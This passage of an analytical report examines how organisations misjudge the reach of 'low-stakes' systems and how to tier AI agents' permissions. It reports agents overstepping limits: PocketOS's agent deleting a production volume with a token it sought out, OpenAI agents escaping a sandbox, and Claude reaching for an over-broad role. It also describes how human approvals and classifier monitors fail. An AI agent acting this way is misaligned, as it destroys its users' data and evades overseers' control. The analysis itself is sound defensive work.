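| CISA test, 2024 advisory: public web server | Leaders accepted the risk of a known flaw | Keys that controlled hundreds of servers | Reached something rated higher |
| Amazon, 2025: a cost-reporting service | None published | A role with broader permissions than expected | Stayed on the first system |
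| PocketOS, 2026: staging environment | Separate from production | A web domain token that worked on the whole account | Reached something rated higher |
| Vercel, 2026: Context.ai's cloud systems | Context.ai identified one affected customer | A stolen token for a Vercel employee's account | Reached another organisation |
| OpenAI, May 2026: two employees' devices | None published | Access to repositories with signing certificates | Probably reached something rated higher |
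| OpenAI, July 2026: package server | A tool for installing software | Internet access and a shared credential | Reached another organisation |
| Railway, 2026: a build credential | Only for completing builds | A second internal system that accepted it | Reached something rated higher |

Nine of the twelve spread to something more important or to another organisation, but that share mostly reflects which cases people publish.

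### Errors that recur

Some of these systems deserved their low-stakes rating, judged only by what they held. LastPass, and apparently OpenAI with its package server, correctly assessed what a system held but mistakenly relied on that to judge what could be reached from it.

Trusting a label is a similar mistake, but it takes even less thought. Labels such as "staging", "unused" and "build" record what somebody intended, which doesn't affect what a system or credential can do. When a developer decides what an agent is allowed to do, the label may be the only information they have.

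Old systems make both errors more likely. Microsoft's test application and the eight-year-old passwords that CISA found at a federal agency may have been judged correctly at the start, but they still provided access after people had stopped thinking about them.

A shared credential can remove the isolation between nominally separate systems. PocketOS had separate environments and OpenAI had separate sandboxes, but at each company a single credential worked in more than one of them.

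People also judge weaknesses one at a time. OpenAI repaired the package server without changing which systems it connected. At JPL, an unregistered device, an open gateway and a missing patch probably each looked minor to whoever dealt with it, and nobody seems to have been responsible for considering them together.

Most of the cases involve more than one of these errors, so counting them wouldn't show which does the most damage.

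### Where the cases differ

PocketOS and Amazon suffered accidents, and most of the others suffered intrusions. The package server case falls between the two. The escape was an accident for OpenAI, which never meant its agents to leave the sandbox, but a break-in for Hugging Face. Even in the PocketOS accident, the agent went looking for a token when it got stuck, which an ordinary faulty script would not do.

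Accidents involving agents are no longer rare. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security products, and the total doesn't show how many of the cases affected something important.

A system that leads to important ones only through a long chain can be fairly safe from an agent's mistakes but still be a good starting point for an attack.

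Owners could have looked up the flaw in CISA's web server case and the missing patch at JPL, but not the flaws in the package server, which nobody knew about. At PocketOS, Vercel and Cloudflare, the credentials worked, so a search for software flaws would have missed the main problem.

Whether a human or an agent was acting affected the speed of the damage more than its limits, which depended on permissions.

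### How consistently people score a flaw

Some of the best evidence on this kind of judgement comes from people who score software flaws using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). For each flaw, the scorer answers eight questions, such as whether an attacker needs an account. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, which falls into one of five bands, from none to critical.

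Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS to each score four flaws from written descriptions. One of the eight scoring questions, called Scope, is close to a question about blast radius, because scorers must judge whether a flaw in one component affects resources beyond that component's security boundary.

When participants rated Scope for five flaws, about 60% said each flaw's effects stayed inside the boundary and about 40% said they did not. Judging by similar cases in the official CVSS examples, the majority was right about three of the flaws and wrong about the other two, whose effects did spread. The split was almost the same in all five cases, so it gave almost no indication of whether a flaw's effects spread. One participant compared people's opinions to "coin tosses", and with a 60–40 split, two people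 chosen at random would agree only about 52% of the time.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of their original flaws, mixed in with two new ones. Of these people, 68% put at least one flaw in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed. 27 went up and 24 went down, so people were inconsistent rather than generally more cautious or more relaxed.

These figures probably overstate how inconsistent everyday scoring is. Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose questions and flaws that experts argue about, and their participants worked alone, although 55% said that colleagues always or often reviewed their scores at work. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to accuracy, but people who consulted the official documents while scoring were more accurate.

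The severity of a flaw is also different from the importance of the system it affects. The same flaw has the same CVSS base score on an empty test server and on a payroll server. FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, says the score should not be used to measure risk. Optional scores can reflect local conditions, but only 55% of the participants used them at work.

The study therefore can't show how well owners rate their own systems. Unlike the participants, owners know the system, but they also have to answer a much vaguer question. If people with a fixed method and a written description can't agree on whether the effects of one flaw spread, owners are unlikely to agree easily about a whole system.

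### Systems in the wrong category

US inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, have audited ratings of whole systems. Staff who handle patients' complaints at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) use a system called PATS-R, which contains veterans' personal information and connects to a patient records system rated high. The VA inspector general's *Audit of Security and Access Controls for the Patient Advocate Tracking System-Replacement* (2026) found that officials had kept PATS-R's rating at low, even though a privacy assessment in January 2023 had recommended high.

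The VA moved PATS-R to a new cloud environment that November without the reassessment its policy required, and the system's owner could not justify the omission. Officials raised the rating to moderate only after the auditors questioned it in 2025. The VA was still reviewing the rating when the audit came out.

Someone had identified the danger in writing, but the VA failed to act on the assessment. One of its rules may have contributed. The VA classed PATS-R as a minor application that inherited its controls from its hosting platform, and only applications rated low or moderate could do this. A high rating would therefore have caused an administrative problem, although the auditors don't say that this influenced anyone.

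The people who used PATS-R would have been poor judges of its blast radius. VA OIG surveyed a sample of 261 users, and 77% of respondents had never used it to view medical records and did not know they could. The control for hiding those records from people who did not need them was also broken. One user could still see the records after a coordinator switched it on for them.

The arm of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that runs air traffic control had for years rated every system low or moderate. Many of these systems provided safety-critical services, according to the Department of Transportation OIG. *New Audit Announcements* records that in August 2017 the FAA told managers it was changing the ratings of 61 systems. When nobody uses the top of a scale, one careless owner is unlikely to be the cause. People may have been comparing each system with others around it that were just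 as important.

Correcting a rating doesn't immediately protect the system. AVweb's *FAA Audit* reports that in a later audit of 45 high-impact systems, 1,836 of 16,245 required protections (about 11%) were not fully in place, according to the FAA's own records.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power producer, had a documented process for categorizing its information systems, and its security staff understood it well. But TVA OIG's *Information Systems Categorization Process* (2019) found that the TVA treated connections between systems inconsistently. Of ten systems related to critical infrastructure, only four had properly documented connections that the TVA had taken into account. Three had records that mentioned connections without naming the other systems. The TVA also had not yet rated 75 websites, 19 systems related to private information and 46 components of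 larger systems.

Three TVA systems had missed their three-yearly review because they were rated low and staff had decided to review the others first. That was a sensible way to handle a backlog, but it means a system wrongly rated low is among the last to have its rating corrected.

The National Archives' inspector general (NARA OIG) found that system owners were rating systems with incomplete forms or without the required federal standard. It warned that ratings could also be too high, which would waste money. The public record may contain fewer overly high ratings partly because auditors have less reason to look for them.

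None of these audits gives the share of all systems that are in the wrong category. They show that wrong ratings occur even where the law requires a method, and that some last for years. It is hard to say that the owners misjudged their systems, because VA officials had a good assessment and did not follow it, while the TVA had not assessed many of its systems at all. It is also unclear whether anyone had looked properly in the case of the power companies' empty lists.

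### Why developers expect no trouble

Interviews give some idea of why developers rate a system as unimportant. For *Software security in practice*, Assal, Morkonda and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 professional developers in North America. Some thought that attackers would not be interested in their applications or that their company was too small to be a target. "For a small company, nobody will usually attack," one said. The same developer thought a breach would not hurt a small company's reputation much, and expected less blame for a bad security decision than for an ordinary bug.

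These are separate beliefs about how likely an attack is, how much harm it would do and who would bear the loss. None of them concerns what else someone could reach from the software. The belief about attackers also doesn't help judge the risk from an agent, which can delete a small company's database without targeting the company.

*DASP* (2022), a study of why organisations adopt security practices, reports that some people in the games industry suggested security was unnecessary if they handled no sensitive information. They were rating systems by the information they handle, in almost the same words a formal method would use. A developer of embedded systems (the software inside devices) did not know whether any security rules applied to that work, so did not worry about it.

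Others assume that somebody else has dealt with the problem. Most developers surveyed for *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) accepted that looking for vulnerabilities was part of their job as reviewers, but seven of those interviewed assumed that another team or software component was responsible for security. That assumption may be reasonable in each case, but if everyone makes it, nobody checks for vulnerabilities.

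*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners about agents, followed by a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 82% were more willing to grant an agent a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 98% were more willing if the permission was read-only.

Both preferences are sensible if the person is right about the environment and the files. PocketOS and OpenAI were wrong about their environments, and PocketOS's agent got its token just by reading a file.

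How much independence developers give coding agents seems to depend less on the activity than one might expect. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about how much independence they allowed in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities for about 2%. The remaining 70% fitted neither pattern and may partly reflect developers' differing views about which activities are risky.

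The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving agent actions without close review more often than the other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. Wu and colleagues can't say why. These developers may have been relying on later checks, and the survey did not cover whether the agent could affect the safety-critical part of the system.

Developers who knew about past incidents were not more cautious either. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. They do not claim that knowing about incidents causes less careful review, but the gap gives little support to the idea that learning about incidents makes people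 more careful.

### What hindsight adds

The links in the table look obvious because somebody has already picked them out. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

Suppose a company has 500 systems, and 100 of them hold a credential with more access than it needs. One of those credentials leads to an incident. Readers of the postmortem will wonder how anyone could have missed it. An assessor who had predicted an incident at all 100 systems would have been wrong about 99 of them.

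But an assessor who said only that each of the 100 credentials gave too much access would have been right. Hindsight distorts opinions about how likely an incident was more than opinions about what was connected to what. From the day PocketOS created its token, a test could have shown that the token could delete the production database, but no test could have shown whether an agent would find it that April.

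A fairer question is therefore whether the owner could have found the link beforehand with reasonable effort. Staff already had warnings about the web server in CISA's test and about OpenAI's package server. The route to LastPass's backups through an employee's home computer was harder to foresee, and the unknown flaws in the package server were harder still.

The Cloudflare and Amazon cases ended well, even though both companies made the same kinds of error as the owners in the worst cases. So the errors alone can't explain why some incidents spread. The barriers, the actor's aims and luck also matter.

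There is also little proof that the owners held the views in the table's second column before they knew the outcome. The main exceptions are the CISA test, LastPass, Context.ai and OpenAI's package server, where people acted on a view at the time. Most of the other entries come from labels or later accounts.

### What a fair test would record

A fair test would start with systems chosen at random. Each owner would rate their system's importance, give reasons, and list every other system that someone could affect from it. Owners would also estimate the chance that a compromise would reach something more important, separately for an intruder and for an agent's mistake. The record would need to include the date and the permissions in force.

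Someone else would then trace the links without seeing the owner's answers. If an owner listed four systems and the tracer found ten, including three of the owner's four, the owner would have identified 30% of the known reach. This part of the test doesn't need an incident, so it could produce results within weeks.

A colleague would rate the same systems independently, and the owner would rate them again some months later, as in the CVSS study. This would distinguish owners who consistently rate too low from those whose ratings are erratic.

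Checking the estimated chances would take longer. If owners estimate a 5% chance that a compromise of their system would spread, about ten of 200 later compromises should spread. If 40 do, the estimates were far too low.

Researchers could measure hindsight bias by giving reviewers the original records without the outcomes and asking which compromises had spread. If the reviewers did no better than chance, the links were less obvious than they look in a postmortem.

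The tracer would miss some links too, so the test would tend to make owners look better informed than they are.

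## Giving agents permissions according to consequence

To set an agent's permissions by consequence, an organisation first rates each system, or each kind of action, by how much harm a failure could do. It then attaches permissions and approvals to each rating. For example, an agent might be allowed to change anything on a low-rated system, need a person's approval for each change on a medium-rated one, and have no access to a high-rated one. Later, the organisation checks whether the ratings are still accurate.

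Permissions are only as good as the ratings they are based on. Owners overlook systems, trust labels and judge a system by what it holds, so any organisation that adopts tiering should expect some of its low ratings to be wrong.

### What current guidance recommends

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) released guidance on agents that it had written with the US National Security Agency and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Its conclusion is a little more permissive, advising organisations to begin with clearly defined low-risk tasks and to deploy agents in stages.

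The agencies want each organisation's own designers or operators to classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to decide which ones need a person's approval. They suggest requiring several agents to agree on moderate-stakes actions, and requiring a person's approval as well for high-stakes actions.

The agencies say the agent must not decide for itself when it needs approval. This is sensible because agents can misjudge blast radius in the same way developers do. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's article about permissions in its coding agent, lists one cause of dangerous actions as an agent mistaking a shared resource for a test resource.

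The agencies do not define "low-risk", so it is unclear whether a task still counts as low-risk when its system is linked to something important. They do regard such links as dangerous. In one of their scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An intruder who takes over a "low-risk tool" that the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments. Whoever called the tool low-risk had presumably considered only its job. The agencies also recommend analysing the whole system, because studying one component at a time misses risks from how components interact. But a developer who read only the advice about low-risk tasks could easily repeat the mistake in the scenario.

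Singapore's framework gives more help with the rating itself. It was launched in January 2026 (Singapore's digital ministry, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote it, has since revised it with comments from more than 60 companies. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), lists factors that affect how harmful a failure would be, including the importance of the business processes the agent supports, its access to sensitive data, and whether it can change data or only read it. It also lists factors that affect how likely a failure is, such as the agent's autonomy and the complexity of its task.

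IMDA's lists include connections, but mainly those to outside systems. To illustrate the risk, IMDA contrasts an agent that sends data to other companies' services with one that has only "sandboxed or internal tools". OpenAI's package server would fall in the second group because it was an internal tool. IMDA also recommends mapping an agent's workflows to see how untrusted data could move through them. This would reveal some internal links, but it might miss a forgotten credential that no workflow uses, like the one PocketOS's agent found.

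IMDA also leaves the rating to the organisation, but it suggests dividing the work. Leaders define the permitted uses and the limits on data access, product teams design the agent, and security teams set basic protections. At PwC Singapore, one of IMDA's examples, the owner of a report-drafting agent confirms that the use is appropriate, while a separate technology risk team helps assess the risks and advises on access. Someone other than the owner therefore has a chance to notice a wrong rating.

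### One company's tiers

IMDA's framework also describes a scheme that Dayos, a Singapore automation company, uses for its own IT requests. Before its agent started work, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step.

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
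| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status questions | Complete the request without an engineer |
| 2 | 30% | Diagnosing failed connections, correcting links between systems | Propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 3 | 10% | Production releases, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

Dayos did its own rating of actions rather than systems. None of its three questions is about connections, but someone scoring the harm from a mistake could consider them.

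Access requests may not belong in the lowest tier. Dayos considers every action in that tier reversible, but while it can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, it can't undo what somebody read or copied in the meantime. A reviewer audits a sample of these requests biweekly, so mistaken access could last until the next audit, or longer if the sample misses it. This may not matter if the requests are only for harmless applications, but IMDA does not report which applications they cover.

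Tencent, the Chinese technology company, comes closer to taking an agent's connections into account. Users of its coding agent can set looser permissions for a low-risk project, such as a prototype with no production credentials, and stricter ones for a project that can reach secrets or release systems. But the user has to know which credentials are present and what they do. PocketOS would probably have called its staging work low-risk, because it believed its token could only manage web domains.

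### Why not be strict everywhere

Strict rules usually require a person's approval, and people soon approve by habit, so applying the strictest rules to every system has a drawback, even though it would remove the need to rate systems by consequence.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved roughly 93% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. A later Anthropic article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate does not on its own prove that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

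Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers, who did not know which behaviour it measured. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have cared less about damaging it than developers would on a real project. The decline during a session fits the idea that approval becomes a habit, but testers who approved quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests. Anthropic used the study to promote auto mode, in which a model rather than a person checks the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

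Many users avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about a command.

Users may pay more attention when they are asked larger questions less often. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't simply approve everything. But some of them probably wanted a different design and saw no danger in the plan, so the figure doesn't show that people are good at spotting risk in plans.

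The actions that most need a person's attention seem to be rare. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by its customers' agents for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An organisation that required approval only for these would interrupt its agents about once every 125 actions. About 80% of all the actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

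Claude classified each action in isolation. Somebody who sees only a command to delete a storage volume may assume that a backup exists. Reading a file of passwords can look harmless even if the agent later uses one of them. The 0.8% is therefore a rough guide to how often an organisation would have to ask, and it could leave out some of the actions that matter most.

People also relax supervision for reasons that have little to do with harm. In the same study, Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, probably in part because approving every step of a long task is tedious. New Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so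 they were still watching. But nobody could have interrupted the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds. With tiered permissions, people are at least meant to decide where to relax supervision based on the possible harm.

As agents become more useful, developers also lose more by refusing them access. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have rejected outright the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. It now grants such access routinely and says its developers are more productive as a result.

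### What a few wrong ratings can do

A hypothetical company has 200 systems, and a failure on any of 20 of them would be serious. Owners rate 12 of those 20 high and everything else low. They have rated 192 systems correctly, or 96%, but the 188 rated low include 8 where a failure would be serious.

The company then gives an agent wide permissions on 50 low-rated systems chosen at random. On average, 50 × 8/188 of these are serious, which is about two. The agent avoids all 8 only if every one of them is among the 138 low-rated systems it was not given. The chance of that is

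138/188 × 137/187 × 136/186 × … × 131/181 ≈ 0.08

so the chance that the agent gets at least one serious system is about 92%. With only 10 low-rated systems, it would be about 36%.

Better ratings would reduce the problem but not remove it. If owners had correctly rated 18 of the 20 serious systems, 2 would remain among the 182 rated low. An agent with access to 50 of those 182 would still have nearly an even chance of reaching at least one of the 2 serious ones.

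An agent with permissions on a serious system may never damage it, or even use it. To compare policies, suppose that each serious system has a 2% chance of a serious accident in a year under wide permissions, 1% under moderate permissions, and 0.2% under strict permissions. These figures are also invented.

| Policy | Serious systems rated low | Expected serious accidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate permissions everywhere | 8 | 0.20 |
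| Strict on high-rated systems, wide on low-rated ones | 8 | 0.18 |
| The same tiers with perfect ratings | 0 | 0.04 |
| Strict on high-rated systems, moderate on low-rated ones | 8 | 0.10 |

If every rating were correct, setting permissions by consequence would cut the expected number of accidents by four-fifths compared with moderate permissions everywhere. With 8 wrong ratings, nearly all of that benefit disappears, and with 9 the company would do slightly worse than if it had rated nothing. The misrated systems account for about 87% of the remaining accidents because they are high-stakes systems with the loosest permissions.

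In practice, developers put agents where there is work to do, not on systems chosen at random. A busy build server may be more likely than a forgotten archive to get an agent, and also more likely to connect to something important. If so, the example understates the risk.

### A minimum for every tier

In the table's last row, low-rated systems also get moderate permissions, and the expected number of accidents falls from 0.18 to 0.10 while the ratings stay the same. The best precedent is the grid, where NERC's reviewers chose to strengthen the minimum for low-rated systems even though bright-line criteria were already in place.

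The minimum mostly restricts systems that don't need the protection. In the example, developers would lose wide permissions on 180 harmless systems to protect 8 others. If the minimum adds more approval requests, people may also approve them by habit or switch them off.

A minimum safeguard that limits what an agent can reach avoids this problem. When Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox that let it write only inside the project folder and denied it network access by default, permission requests fell by 84%, because the agent could do more without asking. But someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and tasks that need the network are hard to run inside it. Anthropic also found that stronger isolation, in which the agent ran in a sealed virtual machine, kept out the software that companies use to monitor their computers for intrusions.

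A minimum works best when it applies automatically, unlike Vercel's optional label for sensitive settings.

### Rating by reach

An organisation can also try to correct the ratings by tracing what each system connects to. Microsoft's breach is a good reason to do this, since it began in a test tenant that was accurately labelled.

Tracing connections takes work, and the result depends heavily on which ones the assessor counts, as Powell's network showed. A strict assessor might rate so many systems high that the ratings aren't useful, and any rating can go out of date when somebody saves a new credential.

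Some organisations restrict an agent's connections so they have fewer to trace. OpenAI's redesign after the Hugging Face intrusion is the most thorough example. IMDA describes a simpler example at the drug company MSD, where agents built into another company's software can act only within that software by default. When Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, first introduced coding agents, it kept them off critical infrastructure and systems with more sensitive data. It also barred them from using MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools.

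GovTech chose systems by rating their content, but the ban on MCP made the low ratings safer to rely on. The ban also limits what the agents can do. GovTech has begun to allow approved MCP connections, after building central monitoring and testing its controls.

### Narrow and short-lived credentials

The joint guidance recommends limiting each credential to the resources, operations and time that a task needs, and replacing long-lived credentials with ones that expire when the task is done. IMDA adds that people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. That rule would not have helped at PocketOS, whose staff were allowed to delete their own database.

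Limiting what a credential can do and shortening its life prevent different problems. PocketOS needed a token that could only manage domains. A token with full powers that expired after an hour would still have lasted far longer than the nine seconds the agent needed. Shorter-lived credentials would have helped more at the federal agency where CISA's team found working passwords that nobody had changed for eight years.

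A narrow credential can limit an agent even on a system everyone knows is important. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company described in IMDA's framework, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. The system blocks any attempt by the agent to exceed either limit.

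This takes regular effort from someone who knows what the task requires. The director has to set the limits every month, and a busy person might add a generous margin to avoid doing it again. It also depends on suppliers, because some services, such as Prisma Postgres, don't let customers limit what a credential can do.

Agents can also create credentials that are too broad. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode stopped the attempt, which could otherwise have created a credential with far more access than the task required.

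### Separate backups

A backup can undo damage to a system that everyone underrated, provided the same credential or fault cannot destroy both the system and the backup. PocketOS is the clearest example, since it recovered its recent data only from copies that Railway kept at another site.

Separate copies cost money to store, and the owner has to practise restoring them to know they work. They also give intruders another target. Intruders copied LastPass customers' vaults from backups in cloud storage, although the company's production database was intact. An owner who adds a backup therefore has to protect it as carefully as the original and use different credentials for each.

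Backups didn't help Vercel's customers after somebody read their passwords. Restoring a database also doesn't cancel an email or a payment that an agent sent while the data was wrong.

### Confirming irreversible actions

An organisation can require a person to approve deletions, payments and messages to outsiders on every system. This rule still protects a system that somebody has rated as less important than it is, whereas permissions based on the rating would not. PocketOS's agent was working on a staging task when it issued a command that deleted a production volume. A confirmation that the agent could not skip would have given somebody a chance to see what the command would delete.

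Requiring an agent to ask for approval can be worthwhile even on a system that really is minor. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant and a gym's booking system. To get its user into a class, the assistant removed another customer from the waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. The harm was small, but it fell on someone who had no say in the assistant's permissions.

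Someone still has to decide which actions count as consequential. IMDA lists permanent deletion, payments and sending communications. The joint guidance mentions deleting "critical records", but the owner still has to know which records are critical. A rule about irreversible actions could also miss an agent that reads a secret and passes it on, because reading the secret changes nothing.

The main drawback is that approvals require reviewers' attention. In Anthropic's test, only about 17% of testers refused the dangerous command early in a session, before they had seen many requests, so making requests rarer may not be enough to make people careful. IMDA suggests keeping requests short, stating the risk clearly and asking for a written reason before a high-risk approval. It also suggests tracking how often reviewers refuse, since a very low rate may mean they approve everything. A low rate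 may also mean the agent rarely proposes anything bad, so a better check would be to insert a known bad request from time to time, as Anthropic did.

Anthropic's alternative is to let a model do most of the checking. In its test, the model did far better than people and didn't get worse as the session went on. It did less well on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, missing 17% of them. Anthropic reports that in most of the misses it examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

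Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This is sensible if they review a few changes carefully, but the same article gives little reason to expect that care from someone who has been approving requests all day. The recommendation also depends on reviewers knowing which changes affect production.

A delay doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Railway, for example, now waits 48 hours before it permanently deletes a volume. It has to store the data for those two extra days, and a customer who needs data gone at once has to wait. A delay that long would be impractical for many payments and most emails.

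### Rating again after a change

The joint guidance and Singapore's framework both treat a rating as temporary. In the joint guidance's purchasing scenario, the company checks the agent's permissions only at installation, and other agents later come to rely on that agent. IMDA recommends deciding in advance which events will trigger a review, including a new model, a changed tool, odd behaviour or a change in the business. A small change to an agent's instructions might need only a light review, while a new model or more autonomy might need a full one.

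A written rule is not enough. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs skipped a reassessment that the department's policy required. OpenAI missed a similar chance to reassess in July, when it repaired its package server without changing which systems the server connected.

Reviews take time from other work, and people who face too many may start to approve ratings as automatically as they approve commands. Automated checks could catch some changes with less effort. The joint guidance recommends checking an agent's authority at every request, so that an approval from months ago does not remain in force by default. This stops an agent from using permissions that somebody has withdrawn, but it does not help if the current policy still allows too much.

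The hardest changes to catch are those made by someone other than the owner, like the engineer saving a credential in the wiki example. None of IMDA's example triggers clearly covers this, and the wiki's owner would have no reason to ask for a review. The engineer is the person most likely to know that the wiki's reach has grown, but may be thinking only about getting a status page to work.
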